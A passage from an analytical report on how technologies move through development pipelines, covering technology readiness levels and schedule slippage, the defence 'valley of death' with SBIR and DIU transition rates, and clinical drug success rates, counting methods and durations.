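Dubos and colleagues reported an R² of 0.94 for the average curve. R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a fitted curve accounts for, so this value suggests that readiness explains nearly all the differences in slippage. Edmund Conrow, a specialist in project risk, argued that the figure should be adjusted for the small amount of data. El-Khoury and Kenley report that he obtained adjusted values of 0.52 and 0.02 when he repeated the calculations. In a later paper on the same 28 programmes, *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program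 Schedule Change* (2011), Conrow's own regression of schedule change gave an R² of 0.26.

The adjustment alone can't account for the gap, because it only lowers 0.94 to 0.92 when applied to five averages and a curve with two fitted constants. Conrow must have fitted something other than the five averages, or fitted them differently. El-Khoury and Kenley don't explain what his two adjusted values refer to, so it is hard to judge how damaging the value of 0.02 is.

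The more important difference is between predicting average slippage and predicting the slippage of a single programme. Averaging the programmes at each level removes the variation among them, leaving five numbers that fall steadily and that an exponential fits well. A single programme, however, may finish on time or take three times as long. The averages and ranges that Dubos and colleagues published imply, on a rough calculation, that the starting level accounts for between a quarter and a half of the variation among individual programmes. Conrow's 0.26 is at the lower end of this range. The two sides' results are therefore compatible. Average slippage falls clearly as starting readiness rises, but the starting level is a weak guide to any single programme.

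In *Spacecraft Technology Portfolio*, a 2010 conference paper, Dubos and Saleh, two of the three original researchers, wrote that maturity alone couldn't explain the extent and variability of schedule slippage. They treated a spacecraft as a collection of instruments, each with its own readiness level, because the slowest instrument can delay the whole launch. If each of five instruments independently has an 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all five are ready is 33%. In their simulations, spacecraft took longer to deliver when the instruments started at lower readiness levels and when there were more of them.

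El-Khoury and Kenley reviewed this debate and other attempts to relate readiness to cost and schedule, several of which had reported R² values of around 0.9. They accept that the correlation is useful but call readiness only a partial measure of risk, because it doesn't measure how difficult the remaining work is. The remaining work may be easy for a technology at TRL 2 and long and expensive for one at TRL 6. They also draw on Conrow's distinction between how likely a problem is and how serious it would be. A low readiness level at launch makes an overrun more likely, but the size of the overrun is harder to predict.

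### Whether immaturity causes the overruns

A correlation between immature technology and overruns doesn't prove that one causes the other, because a programme's ambition could explain both. An organisation that wants a helicopter far better than any existing one has to use new technology, but it also faces a harder design, a longer schedule and more opportunities for politicians to change the budget. Such a programme might overrun even if every component were mature.

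Defense Department programmes have also struggled for reasons other than immature technology. GAO attributed the Comanche's use of immature sensors and electronics to inflexible performance requirements, and noted that its overruns also came from changes in the programme's scope, funding and pace. In 2025 the Secretary of the Navy cut the Constellation class of frigates from 20 ships to two, after what GAO describes as years of design instability. Long programmes are vulnerable more generally. By the department's historical averages, an 11-year development programme goes through four programme managers and seven Secretaries of Defense, and costs 30% more than planned.

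Within the Comanche programme, the less mature technologies caused more trouble, which suggests that immaturity itself does some harm. This is plausible because when a sensor turns out to be too heavy, engineers who have already designed an aircraft around it have to redo their work, whereas a laboratory team only has to redo the sensor. But neither the GAO cases nor the NASA data show how much of the overrun would disappear if a programme with the same goals waited until its technologies were mature. That would require comparing similarly ambitious programmes that started with technologies at different levels of maturity.

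Part of the effect also comes from when a programme is counted as starting. A programme that begins at TRL 4 has more steps left than one that begins at TRL 7, and its managers have to estimate how long all of them will take. Waiting for the technology to mature moves the uncertain work to a period before anyone has promised a date, but it doesn't necessarily make the technology arrive sooner. Ford added voice controls to the Jaguar without any overrun, but it had begun developing them by 1983 and they reached customers in a 1999 model. Hughes put off developing its satellite until a new solar cell had matured, which took over ten years.

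Managers can also close the gap between the technology and the product by lowering the product's requirements. The Navy put an existing weapon ejection system in the Virginia-class submarine when the new one failed to mature as expected. This protected the schedule and may well have been the right decision, but the submarine was not quite the one the Navy had planned. Some of the benefit of the TRL 7 rule therefore comes from discouraging ambitious designs, which would reduce overruns even if maturity itself had no effect.

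The slippage figures are most useful to forecasters for correcting estimates made in advance. A team that expects to finish in three years from TRL 4 is probably too optimistic, and the slippage in the NASA programmes gives a rough idea of how much. The Army's planned transition times need the same correction, but the times that Peisen's team collected don't, because they already include the delays.

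## The gap between laboratory demonstration and operational prototype

The overruns in the previous section happened in programmes that an organisation had decided to build. Many technologies never get that far. They work in a laboratory or on a test aircraft, at about TRL 4 to 6, but nobody turns them into a prototype that works in real operating conditions (TRL 7). Engineers and defence officials call this gap the "valley of death". The National Research Council's *Accelerating Technology Transition* (2004) uses the phrase for the difficulty of putting proven technologies to use.

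Peisen's interviews give a time for the last part of the gap but no probability of crossing it, and a pipeline model needs both.

### Why technologies stall

In the US Defense Department, research money often ends before acquisition money begins. Categories 6.1 to 6.3 of the department's research and development budget pay for research and early experimental prototypes. From 6.4 onwards, the money goes to programme offices, which develop particular systems for use. *Explaining the valley of death in defense technology* (Acquisition Talk, 2019) places the valley of death between 6.3 and 6.4. Since programme offices budget years ahead, a successful laboratory test often comes too late for the next budget.

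The wait is hardest on small companies. Magnuson's *Valley of Death* describes firms that receive a couple of million dollars, deliver the promised prototype, then run out of cash while the department works through its budget process. The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), through which US agencies fund research by small firms, is designed to stop paying at this point. Phase I pays for a proof of concept and Phase II for further development and testing. According to the National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026), a Phase II award is typically $1 million over two years, and the programme pays nothing towards Phase III, in which an agency or a private company develops the result for its own use. The National Academies also cite a 2018 estimate by Alexander that taking even a component from TRL 3 to 6 takes five years and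 costs about $20 million, so a typical Phase II award would cover about a twentieth of the cost.

The work also passes to different people. Up to this point, the goal is to show that something is feasible. Afterwards, according to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), the goal is to show that a factory can produce it and that it serves a military need. This takes knowledge of manufacturing, cost estimation, acquisition rules and operator training, which research teams often lack. The handover may also explain why a project's early speed stops predicting its later speed after TRL 6. Alignment researchers outside AI companies face a similar handover when they want a developer to adopt their method.

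Another cause is that nobody has committed to buy. James Geurts, who used to run acquisition for the US Navy and Special Operations Command, told a 2022 conference that a defence supplier, unlike a commercial one, has to please both the product's users and the separate organisation that pays for it. *Valley of Death Isn’t 'That Big of a Problem,' Military Official Says* (Luckenbaugh, 2022) describes his remedy at Special Operations Command, where the squadron about to deploy with a new system also ran its operational tests. This let the users work out what they needed while the buyers were still deciding.

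A technology with funding and a willing buyer can still stall because its operating environment imposes requirements that laboratory tests did not cover. Three aircraft technologies show how this happens.

### Three aircraft technologies that reached TRL 6

Aerospace companies treat TRL 6 as the gate to product development, according to Aviation Week's *How Can We Be Sure An Aerospace Technology Is Ready*. *Total Technology Readiness Level*, a 2021 report by Yu, Wahls and colleagues from NASA and Boeing, examined three technologies that had passed this gate but had not been adopted on a new aircraft.

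Riblets are tiny grooves on an aircraft's skin that reduce the friction of the air flowing over it. In 1986 NASA flew a Learjet covered in a light plastic film with riblets and measured a drag reduction of up to 8%. Assessors rated the technology TRL 6. But the test flights didn't show how the film would wear in years of airline service or how mechanics would maintain it, and airlines weren't willing to accept the film without that information.

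In May 2021 Lufthansa Technik and the chemical company BASF announced that they would fit a riblet film to Lufthansa Cargo's whole fleet of Boeing 777 freighters in 2022, 36 years after the Learjet flights. Yu and colleagues thought that questions about maintenance and reliability remained even then. A survey in 1999 would have found riblets stuck at TRL 6, and a pipeline model that dropped stuck projects would have recorded them as a failure rather than an extremely long transition.

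Bug-repellent coatings keep dead insects off the front of a wing, where they roughen the surface and increase drag. In 2015, NASA and Boeing tested several coatings on the right wing of a Boeing 757. The aircraft flew from Shreveport, Louisiana, a city known for its insects, and the researchers compared coated with uncoated areas. The coatings performed well in many respects, but applying and maintaining them would have been a problem for airlines, and they changed the colour of the wing. Airlines care how their aircraft look, and the research hadn't treated appearance as a requirement.

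Active flow control blows sweeping jets of air over an aircraft's tail so that the airflow stays attached to the surface for longer, which could allow future aircraft to have smaller, lighter tails. The test on the same 757 confirmed the effect, and NASA and Boeing agreed that the technology had reached TRL 6. But the engineers had supplied the jets with air through a heat exchanger mounted on the outside of the aircraft, which was good enough for a test but not for a product. They hadn't worked out how to integrate or manufacture the system, or how to certify it when the safety of the flight would depend on it.

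Yu and colleagues attribute these problems to timing. Researchers have to start before they know which aircraft will use their technology, so they can't know the exact requirements. Designers of a new aircraft only consider technologies that are already near TRL 6. By the time researchers learn the requirements, they have too little time left to meet them, and the gap gets worse as companies shorten their design cycles.

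As a remedy, Yu and colleagues propose that researchers and aircraft designers agree early on which practical requirements matter, such as maintenance, certification and production speed. Boeing was building up to 60 of its 737s a month in 2019, so a part that saves fuel but slows production may not be worth using. They say this cooperation raises the success rate but give no data. They chose three technologies that had stalled and didn't compare them with technologies that made it onto an aircraft, so they can't show that early attention to these requirements leads to success. They also recognise that detailed analysis too early can end work on a technology before anyone understands it.

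The technologies may also have lacked a suitable new aircraft. A smaller tail is most useful on a new design, and according to Aviation Week, Airbus and Boeing have not launched an entirely new single-aisle airliner in decades. Manufacturers guarantee an aircraft's performance to its first customers before they complete the detailed design, which gives them a strong reason to leave out anything uncertain. Better preparation would not remove either obstacle.

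### How many technologies get across

The best data on how often technologies cross the gap come from two US defence programmes. The National Academies analysed SBIR together with STTR, a sister programme for small firms that work with research institutions. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) covers awards made in fiscal years 2016 to 2023 by the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that pays companies to adapt commercial technology for military use. The table shows what each figure counts.

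| Step | Counted among | Share that passed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIR/STTR Phase I to Phase II, most firms | Phase I awards, 2012–2018 | 45–50% | National Academies |
| The same, firms with more than 50 Phase I awards in five years | Phase I awards, 2012–2018 | About 60% | National Academies |
| SBIR/STTR to other federal funding of at least $1.5 million | 5,919 firms with awards, 2012–2020 | 63% | National Academies |
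| SBIR/STTR to a defence procurement contract | Unclear (see below) | 15% | National Academies |
| DIU prototype to production | Projects with at least one completed prototype | 51% | GAO |
| DIU prototype to production | All 450 prototype agreements, finished or not | 14% | GAO |

The Phase I to Phase II rate measures whether the same project continued, because the National Academies matched the texts of the awards. But Phase II is only a second research grant, and a technology crosses the gap in the step from Phase II to Phase III. That step isn't measured directly, since the Defense Department doesn't track Phase III contracts systematically. The law that renewed the programmes in April 2026 added provisions on technology transition and awardee data, according to *Nurturing America’s Seed Fund* in Issues in Science and Technology, and these may eventually provide the missing data.

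For now, the 63% is a substitute. It is close to the 65% that Hernández-Rivera found in a 2023 survey of 1,681 award winners, but both are generous measures of success. The National Academies linked contracts to firms, so a company that won an SBIR award for a sensor counts as a success if it later won a contract for unrelated software. Most of the later defence money also paid for more research, and 85% of the firms that received it had research contracts.

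Procurement contracts are closer to actual use than research contracts. The National Academies report that 15% of the funded firms received one. But this share and the 85% with research contracts add up to exactly 100%, so the 15% may refer only to firms that received later defence funding. The share among all 5,919 firms could then be as low as 5%. Other errors lower the figures. The public records miss classified work and many subcontracts, and a large contractor may buy the small firm or license its patent. Firms that won their first award in 2019 or 2020 also had little time to win later contracts, because the count stopped in 2020.

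The DIU figures differ because they count different things. A project can include several prototypes by competing companies. In one project, two companies each completed a small underwater drone for the Navy in 2019, and one received a production contract in 2023. This project counts as a success in the 51%, although only half of its prototypes went into production, about four years after completion. The 14% understates the chance of production, because some of the 450 agreements were recent and their prototypes unfinished. The chance that a single completed prototype goes into production probably lies between the two.

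The DIU rate also rises with time. It was 41% at the end of fiscal year 2021 (Edwards, 2022, *DIU Reports 31% Rise in Awarded Prototype Other Transaction Contracts*). Delayed contracts like the Navy's may account for part of the increase.

Even if the DIU rate is correct, it would overestimate how often a typical laboratory technology reaches production. DIU looks for products that companies have already developed for commercial markets, and its military partners provide more than 90% of the prototype funding. These projects therefore start with a fairly mature product and an interested buyer, and about half of them still don't reach production. DIU officials told GAO that some prototypes work but the programme office can't secure long-term funding.

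Drug developers face an equivalent gap between laboratory biology and the first trial in people. Outsiders have difficulty measuring it because a company doesn't have to file anything with the FDA until it wants to start that trial. Drug candidates abandoned earlier often leave no public record, so drug attrition is well documented only from Phase I onward.

### Failure or filter

A low pass rate is a problem only if the technologies that drop out were worth having. Heidi Shyu, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, argued that a lack of funding for a prototype doesn't mean a lack of interest in it. On this view, the department wastes good technology because its budget process is slow, and a *bridge programme*, which pays for the work between research and acquisition, would fix the problem.

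Lieutenant General Shaun Morris, who commanded the Air Force centre that develops and buys its aircraft, disagreed. Luckenbaugh reports that he thought the valley of death mainly had "a branding problem". The Air Force needs time to understand its own problems and check whether a technology solves them, and a prototype it rejects may be good technology that doesn't meet its needs. Halcrow, Winn and Kim also challenge the habit of blaming the acquisition side, arguing that people who run prototyping programmes should reconsider how they design them and measure success.

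Both sides have an interest in the answer they give, since research officials want their projects adopted and buyers don't want to be blamed for rejecting them. The three aircraft technologies fit neither account well. Airlines would have welcomed the fuel savings, and NASA had paid for the flight tests, but the technologies still weren't ready for service.

If good projects fail in the gap for lack of funds, giving bridge funding to a project that would otherwise have just missed out should make its adoption more likely. If the gap mostly removes technologies that nobody needs, the extra money should make little difference.

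Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, came close to testing this with the Air Force's SBIR competitions from 2017 to 2019. Three evaluators scored each application, and the budget determined the score needed to win. Firms just above that score were therefore very similar to firms just below it, apart from the award. Howell and colleagues compared the two groups among 2,283 firms that had never won an SBIR award before, and followed them for at least three years.

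The Air Force was running two kinds of competition at the time. In the "conventional" ones it asked for something specific, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft. In the "open" ones, firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need, and had to look for a unit that might buy it. Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of a later defence contract outside SBIR by 11.4 percentage points. This is a large effect, since only about one firm in six in the sample had such a contract. It also raised the chance of venture capital investment by 12 points. Winning a conventional award raised neither chance, and only made the firm more likely to win further SBIR awards.

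A conventional award was worth about $150,000 over nine months and an open one about $50,000 over three, yet the smaller award had the larger effect, which is hard to explain by a simple shortage of money. Howell and colleagues think open awards work because they let firms show the military, and investors, uses for a technology that the military didn't know about. They checked whether open competitions had simply attracted better firms, and found positive effects even among firms that had previously applied to conventional ones.

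The experiment is a limited test of bridge funding because Phase I awards come early and pay for a feasibility report rather than a prototype. The outcome measured is also whether the firm won a contract, which may be for a different technology. One open winner, the rocket company Aevum, received a $4.9 million launch contract two months after its $50,000 award. It can't have developed much in that time, so the award presumably helped the Air Force find something that already existed.

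The larger correlations are less reliable. The National Academies compared SBIR and STTR winners with more than 34,000 other firms that did research for the federal government, and found the winners about 20 percentage points more likely to receive other defence contracts. Firms with five or more Phase I awards accounted for much of the advantage. Agencies choose the winners, though, and a firm that keeps winning was probably already better or better connected. Conventional competitions were the norm for most of the period studied, and Howell and colleagues found that winning one didn't lead to other contracts, so much of the 20-point difference may reflect which firms win rather than the effect of winning. The evidence on DIU is weaker still, because nobody has compared its projects with similar ones that it turned down.

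The evidence therefore supports bridge programmes that find a user, and gives little reason to expect that money alone will get a technology into use. Even finding a first buyer may not be enough. The Washington think tank CNAS says in *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026) that DIU and more flexible contracts have helped narrow the gap between prototype and production, but that the most successful defence start-ups now face a second gap, in which the military buys their products from year to year without giving them a lasting place in its budget. A pipeline model that stops at the first production contract would count these products as successes even if the military stopped buying them a year later.

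## Success rates and durations in clinical drug development

Drug development has a record of failures, which NASA's table of transition times lacks. When a company abandons a drug, there is usually evidence in trial registries, press releases and financial reports, which commercial databases collect. Researchers can therefore count the drugs that were abandoned as well as those that reached patients, and calculate a transition probability for each phase.

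### Pass rates since 2003

The latest figures come from Citeline, a company that sells data on drug pipelines. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, analysed 10,954 programmes from 2014 to 2023, each consisting of one drug and one disease. Success rates were 47.3% in Phase I, 28.0% in Phase II, 55.0% in Phase III and 91.8% in regulatory review. Multiplying these rates gives a 6.7% *likelihood of approval* from Phase I, the chance that a drug entering that phase eventually wins approval. The likelihood is 14% from Phase II and about 50% from Phase III.

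Of 100 programmes that enter Phase I, about 53 stop there, 34 in Phase II, six in Phase III and fewer than one at review. Phase II has the lowest pass rate, but more programmes stop in Phase I because all of them go through it.

Earlier benchmarks, including the best known, by Hay and colleagues (2014), used the same Citeline database. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) lists the phase rates for the two earlier periods in the table.

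| Period | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III | Review | Likelihood of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2011 | 64% | 32% | 60% | 83% | 10.4% |
| 2011–2020 | 52% | 29% | 58% | 91% | 7.9% |
| 2014–2023 | 47% | 28% | 55% | 92% | 6.7% |

Most of the decline happened in Phase I. If the other three rates had stayed at their 2003–2011 values, the fall in Phase I alone would have lowered the likelihood of approval from 10.4% to about 7.7%. In Chancellor's breakdown by three-year period, the Phase I rate fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in 2021–2023. He thinks companies have changed how they use the phase. It used to be a safety check on healthy volunteers, but companies now often enrol patients and look for early signs that the drug works, so they can drop a weak drug before paying for a larger trial.

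Better screening is not the whole explanation, because it should send stronger drugs into Phase II and raise the success rate there, but that rate has fallen slightly too. Chancellor suggests that developers have already found the easier drugs, that existing treatments set a higher standard for new ones, and that a growing share of programmes are for cancer, where most fail. He adds that a falling rate can be a good sign if it means companies are attempting harder diseases.

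Over a longer period, success rates have not declined steadily. *Trends in clinical success rates* (Smietana, Siatkowski and Møller, 2016), an analysis funded by the consultancy McKinsey, put the chance of getting from Phase I to launch at 16.4% for 1996–1999, 7.5% for 2008–2011 and 11.6% for 2012–2014. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collected 60 estimates from 25 publications going back to 1963. The average success rate was about 10% in the 1960s, 20% in the 1980s and 9% in the 2010s.

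Some of this movement may come from how researchers counted. The early studies surveyed companies and often covered fewer than 100 drugs, while later ones use databases with thousands. Estimates for nearly the same years can also differ widely. One study in the collection implies a success rate of 9.5% for drugs from 1963 to 1965, and another implies 1.8% for drugs from American-owned firms from 1963 to 1966.

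### How counting rules change the answer

Some recent studies report success rates about twice as high as Citeline's. Counting drugs instead of drug–disease pairs can produce a gap that large. For example, a hypothetical company with ten drugs tests nine of them against one disease each and the tenth against 11 diseases, which makes 20 drug–disease pairs. Ten pairs pass Phase I, four pass Phase II and two win approval after Phase III, one for the tenth drug and one for one of the other nine. The success rate is 10% by pair (two of 20) and 20% by drug (two of ten).

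A researcher who counts drugs finds that two out of ten succeeded, so a drug's chance of winning approval for at least one disease is 20%. A researcher who counts drug–disease pairs finds that two out of 20 succeeded, so a drug's chance of winning approval for a particular disease is 10%.

A researcher who counts pairs can either calculate a pass rate for each phase and multiply the rates, as Citeline does, or trace every pair from start to finish and calculate the share that reached approval. The two methods agree if the records are complete and every programme has ended. The table shows what happens when either condition fails.

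| Situation | Multiplying phase rates | Tracing whole paths |
|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 10/20 × 4/10 × 2/4 = 10% | 2/20 = 10% |
| No Phase I record for four pairs that passed it | 6/16 × 4/10 × 2/4 = 7.5% | 2/20 = 10% |
| No Phase I record for four pairs that passed and four that failed | 6/12 × 4/10 × 2/4 = 10% | 2/16 = 12.5% |
| One of the four Phase III programmes still running | 10/20 × 4/10 × 2/3 = 13.3% | 2/19 = 10.5% |

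Tracing works well when only successful pairs have gaps in their records, because a researcher can infer the missing Phase I pass for a drug that reached Phase II. But researchers can't fill in a failure that left no record. If failures go missing as often as passes, tracing overestimates the success rate, while multiplying gives the right one. Multiplying also works better with unfinished programmes. A drug still in Phase III has already passed two phases, so leaving it out of the whole-path count discards one of the more promising pairs while keeping all the early failures.

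These choices explain much of the disagreement between real studies. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, traced 41,040 paths in industry data from 2000 to 2015 and found that 13.8% led to approval. Multiplying phase rates from the same data gave them 6.9%, close to Citeline's figure. They prefer the higher number because they think the data for these years are fairly complete, and that the missing phases therefore mostly belong to programmes that advanced.

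Wong and colleagues count every missing earlier phase as a pass. Companies don't always announce that they have abandoned a programme, so the method treats a programme as abandoned if nothing follows within 360 days of the end of its last Phase I trial. The limit is 540 days for Phase II and 900 days for Phase III, which allows time to prepare an application and have it reviewed.

The assumption of complete records is weakest for Phase I. Wong and colleagues describe a 2007 US law as requiring companies to register all clinical trials, but the law exempts Phase I. A drug that failed in Phase I could be missing from the data, while one that passed would appear in Phase II. This would make the 13.8% estimate too high. They repeated the analysis using only data from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, and got similar results with about 30% fewer entries. The estimate is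 therefore stable across the two datasets, but both could miss the same early failures.

The treatment of unfinished programmes biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Wong and colleagues report pass rates of 66.4%, 58.3% and 59.0% for the three phases, with review included in the last. These multiply to 22.8%, well above their whole-path figure of 13.8%. Part of the difference seems to come from a copying error, because 58.3% is also their Phase II rate for infectious diseases, and the rates for all disease areas in the same table average about 49%. Using 49% instead gives a product of 19%. The rest of the difference arises because they leave unfinished programmes out of the whole-path figure, as in the last row of the example. The published data don't show which of the two biases is larger.

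Schuhmacher and colleagues counted drugs instead of drug–disease pairs, so a drug counts once, at its first approval, however many diseases the company tries it on. They compared the number of active ingredients that 18 large companies tested between 2006 and 2022 with the number of new drugs that the FDA approved for those companies. They report a success rate of 14.3%, the mean of the 18 companies' rates. Pooling all the drugs gives 274 approvals for 2,092 ingredients, or 13.1%.

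Schuhmacher and colleagues suggest that 14.3% could serve as a benchmark for the whole industry, but their sample is biased towards success because they chose companies that had existed throughout the period and had been consistently successful in research. Large companies also get about 65% of their new drugs from outside, mainly from small biotechnology firms. When a large company buys a drug that has done well in early trials, the count includes that drug but not the failures of small firms whose drugs nobody bought.

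The companies' reported approval rates range from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen, but Amgen's figure seems to be a mistake, since the table lists 13 approvals for its 95 ingredients, or 13.7%. The next highest rate, Novo Nordisk's 20.7%, is based on six approvals. If every company had the same 13.1% chance with each drug, luck alone would produce a spread about as wide as the corrected one. The data therefore give little reason to expect that a company with a high rate will repeat it.

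The table below compares the main estimates. A drug's lead indication is the disease for which its development is furthest along, so counting lead indications is close to counting drugs.

| Study | Period | What it counts | Method | Likelihood of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chancellor | 2014–2023 | Drug–disease pairs | Multiplying phase rates | 6.7% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | Drug–disease pairs | Multiplying phase rates | 6.9% |
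| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | Drug–disease pairs | Tracing whole paths | 13.8% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | Lead indications | Tracing whole paths | 21.6% |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | 2006–2022 | Drugs of 18 large companies | Approvals divided by drugs tested | 13.1% |

*The endless frontier?*, a study of pharmaceutical productivity, deals with unfinished programmes by counting a project as passing a phase only if it reaches the next one within four years. This treats old and new projects equally, but it can count slow successes as failures. Wong and colleagues found that the median Phase III trial lasts 3.8 years, which leaves little time for anything else within the limit.

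All of these rates also mix scientific failure with business decisions. Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77% of clinical failures to biological causes, mostly lack of efficacy or safety problems, and about 23% to commercial, strategic and other reasons. Several of them disclose that they belong to groups that oppose animal testing, and a high biological share supports their case that animal tests predict poorly. They also count undisclosed reasons as non-biological, so the split is approximate. Chancellor calls poor market prospects a leading cause of discontinuation. Companies choose what they disclose, and outsiders can't check how often "strategic reasons" means that the drug wasn't working.

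### Differences between diseases

The likelihood of approval differs greatly between fields. The table compares Wong and colleagues' whole-path estimates for 2000–2015 with the product of Citeline's phase success rates for 2014–2023.

| Disease area | Wong and colleagues | Chancellor |
|---|---|---|
| All diseases | 13.8% | 6.7% |
| Eye diseases | 32.6% | 11.2% |
| Cardiovascular diseases | 25.5% | 6.0% |
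| Infectious diseases | 25.2% | 8.4% |
| Autoimmune diseases | 15.1% | 9.3% |
| Cancer | 3.4% | 4.7% |

Cancer drugs do much worse than average in both columns, and eye drugs do better than average. Cardiovascular drugs are well above average in one column and below it in the other, so an area's past success rate isn't always a reliable guide to its later one. The two studies differ in method and period, so it is hard to tell how much of the change is real. Vaccines for infectious diseases show an even larger gap between studies. Wong and colleagues give them a 33.4% likelihood of approval, the highest of any group, but CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020* reports that a later analysis of Citeline's data put vaccines at 9.7% for 2011–2020.

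The low rate for cancer is partly due to developers trying each cancer drug on many kinds of tumour, since a drug that might shrink one might shrink others. The data of Wong and colleagues contain about 5.6 drug–disease pairs for every lead indication in cancer, against 1.8 in other fields. Each extra cancer that doesn't respond counts as another failure. Across all pairs, cancer programmes succeed 3.4% of the time and other programmes 20.9%, a sixfold difference. Across lead indications only, the rates are 11.4% and 23.4%, a twofold difference.

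A shift in the mix of diseases can also change the average success rate, even if the rate within each field stays the same. With success rates of 3.4% for cancer and 20.9% for everything else, a rise in cancer's share of programmes from 30% to 50% would lower the overall rate from 15.6% to 12.2%. Chancellor thinks such a shift explains part of the decline since 2014.

Estimated success rates also depend on how a category is defined. Wong and colleagues found that drugs for rare diseases succeed 6.2% of the time, while an earlier analysis of Citeline's data had reported 25.3%. The earlier analysis excluded rare cancers and multiplied the success rates of the individual phases. When Wong and colleagues excluded cancers too, their figure rose to 13.6%.

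Some differences in success rates depend on trial design, including whether a company selects patients using a biomarker, a measurable sign such as a tumour mutation that can indicate who is likely to respond to a drug. Wong and colleagues found that programmes selecting patients this way had a 10.3% likelihood of approval, against 5.5% for those that did not. Most of the programmes with biomarkers were for cancer, where the likelihood was 10.7% with them and 1.6% without. Other fields had too few for a reliable comparison. The advantage disappeared when Wong and colleagues included trials that were testing whether a new biomarker worked. Selecting patients seems to help once someone has found a reliable biomarker, but searching for one adds risk.

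### Genetic evidence for the target

Genetic evidence is one of the best predictors of a drug's success, and it is available before the first trial. Most drugs act on a particular protein, called the target, and people are born with different versions of the gene that makes it. If some versions make a disease more or less common, the protein is probably involved in the disease, and a drug that acts on it is more likely to work. The standard example is the gene PCSK9. Some people inherit an overactive version and have very high cholesterol, and drugs that block the protein lower cholesterol.

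Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, matched 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease with databases of genetic findings. They counted a pair as genetically supported if researchers had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one. Supported pairs were 2.6 times as likely as unsupported ones to get from Phase I to launch. If 9% of unsupported pairs reached launch, for example, about 23% of supported ones would.

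The ratio was 3.7 for evidence from a database of inherited single-gene disorders. It was lower, but still above 2, for evidence from studies that scan the genomes of large populations, where it is often unclear which of several neighbouring genes matters. The more confident researchers were that they had the right gene, the better the evidence predicted success. The size of the gene's effect on the disease made no detectable difference.

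Genetic support helped most in Phases II and III and least in Phase I. This fits the explanation, because the later phases test whether a drug works. The effect also varied by field, and the ratio was above 3 for blood, metabolic, respiratory and endocrine diseases.

These results are retrospective, and most of the genetic findings appeared after the drug programmes had started. Developers mostly didn't know about the evidence, so they can't have produced the result by giving supported drugs more money or patience. But *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, a review of a related method, notes that such comparisons leave it unclear how much a company would gain by choosing targets for their genetic support from the start. The estimate has at least held up over time. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King,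 Davis and Degner, 2019) re-examined a 2015 claim that support doubles the chance of approval, and Minikel and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect with much more genetic data.

Few companies have acted on this. Only 4.8% of the target–disease pairs now in trials have genetic support, hardly more than the 4.2% among pairs that companies have abandoned. One reason is delay, since programmes that began with a genetic finding took on average 13 years from the finding to the first trial and 21 years to approval. Another is that a genetic link is far from enough to produce a drug. Before 2020, population scans had linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes. Excluding drugs with stronger genetic evidence, only one of those genes was the target of a launched drug.

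A planner who knows the disease and the evidence for the target shouldn't use the industry average success rate in a pipeline model. A metabolic drug with genetic support may be ten or more times as likely to succeed as a cancer drug without it, although nobody has measured such combinations precisely.

### How long clinical development takes

Schuhmacher and colleagues put the time from the first human trial to approval at eight to ten years, and the time from the original idea to launch at 14 years on average. Annual figures come from IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials and sells data about them. In *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), IQVIA executive Brian O'Dwyer gives the total duration of clinical development as 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, matching the 2022 peak. He doesn't say whether these are means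 or medians.

A one-year change in duration between 2024 and 2025 is too sudden to reflect only how fast companies work. Drugs that finish in a given year started about a decade earlier, and the mix of diseases differs from year to year. From 2022 to 2025, the typical duration appears to have been nine to ten years, with no clear trend.

The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that both trials and the intervals between them grew longer in 2025, the intervals by three months. O'Dwyer stresses that companies can still save time in these intervals. But total development time rose by about 13 months, so the intervals account for less than a quarter of the increase if the three months are for a whole programme, and just under half if they apply to each of the two gaps between phases. Longer trials probably explain much of the rest. The time needed to enrol patients rose from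 14.9 to 16.3 months.

A peer-reviewed study by Wong and colleagues found median trial durations of 1.6 years in Phase I, 2.9 years in Phase II and 3.8 years in Phase III. For diseases other than cancer, the median time in trials across all three phases ranged from 5.9 to 7.2 years. A total of nine to ten years therefore leaves two to four years for the intervals between phases and the regulatory review, although that total comes from a source covering a different period and different drugs.

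The corresponding median for cancer drugs was 13.1 years, longer than IQVIA's figure for the whole of clinical development. This is probably because cancer trials often follow patients for years to measure survival, and the regulator may approve a drug on earlier results while a trial is still running. In those cases, trial length overstates the time until patients can get the drug.

Wong and colleagues found that Phase II trials were about eight months shorter for drugs that went no further than for drugs that advanced. In Phase III, trials of failed drugs were about three months longer, and in Phase I there was no significant difference. A model that gives failed and successful drugs the same time in each phase is therefore wrong for Phase II, but the error is small relative to the length of the phase.

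Finishing a trial is also much more common than passing a phase. About 81% of Phase II trials in the data ran to completion, but by any count far fewer programmes went on to Phase III. Most drugs that fail in Phase II do so after a completed trial, when the company has already paid for nearly the whole phase.

### Drugs developed with AI

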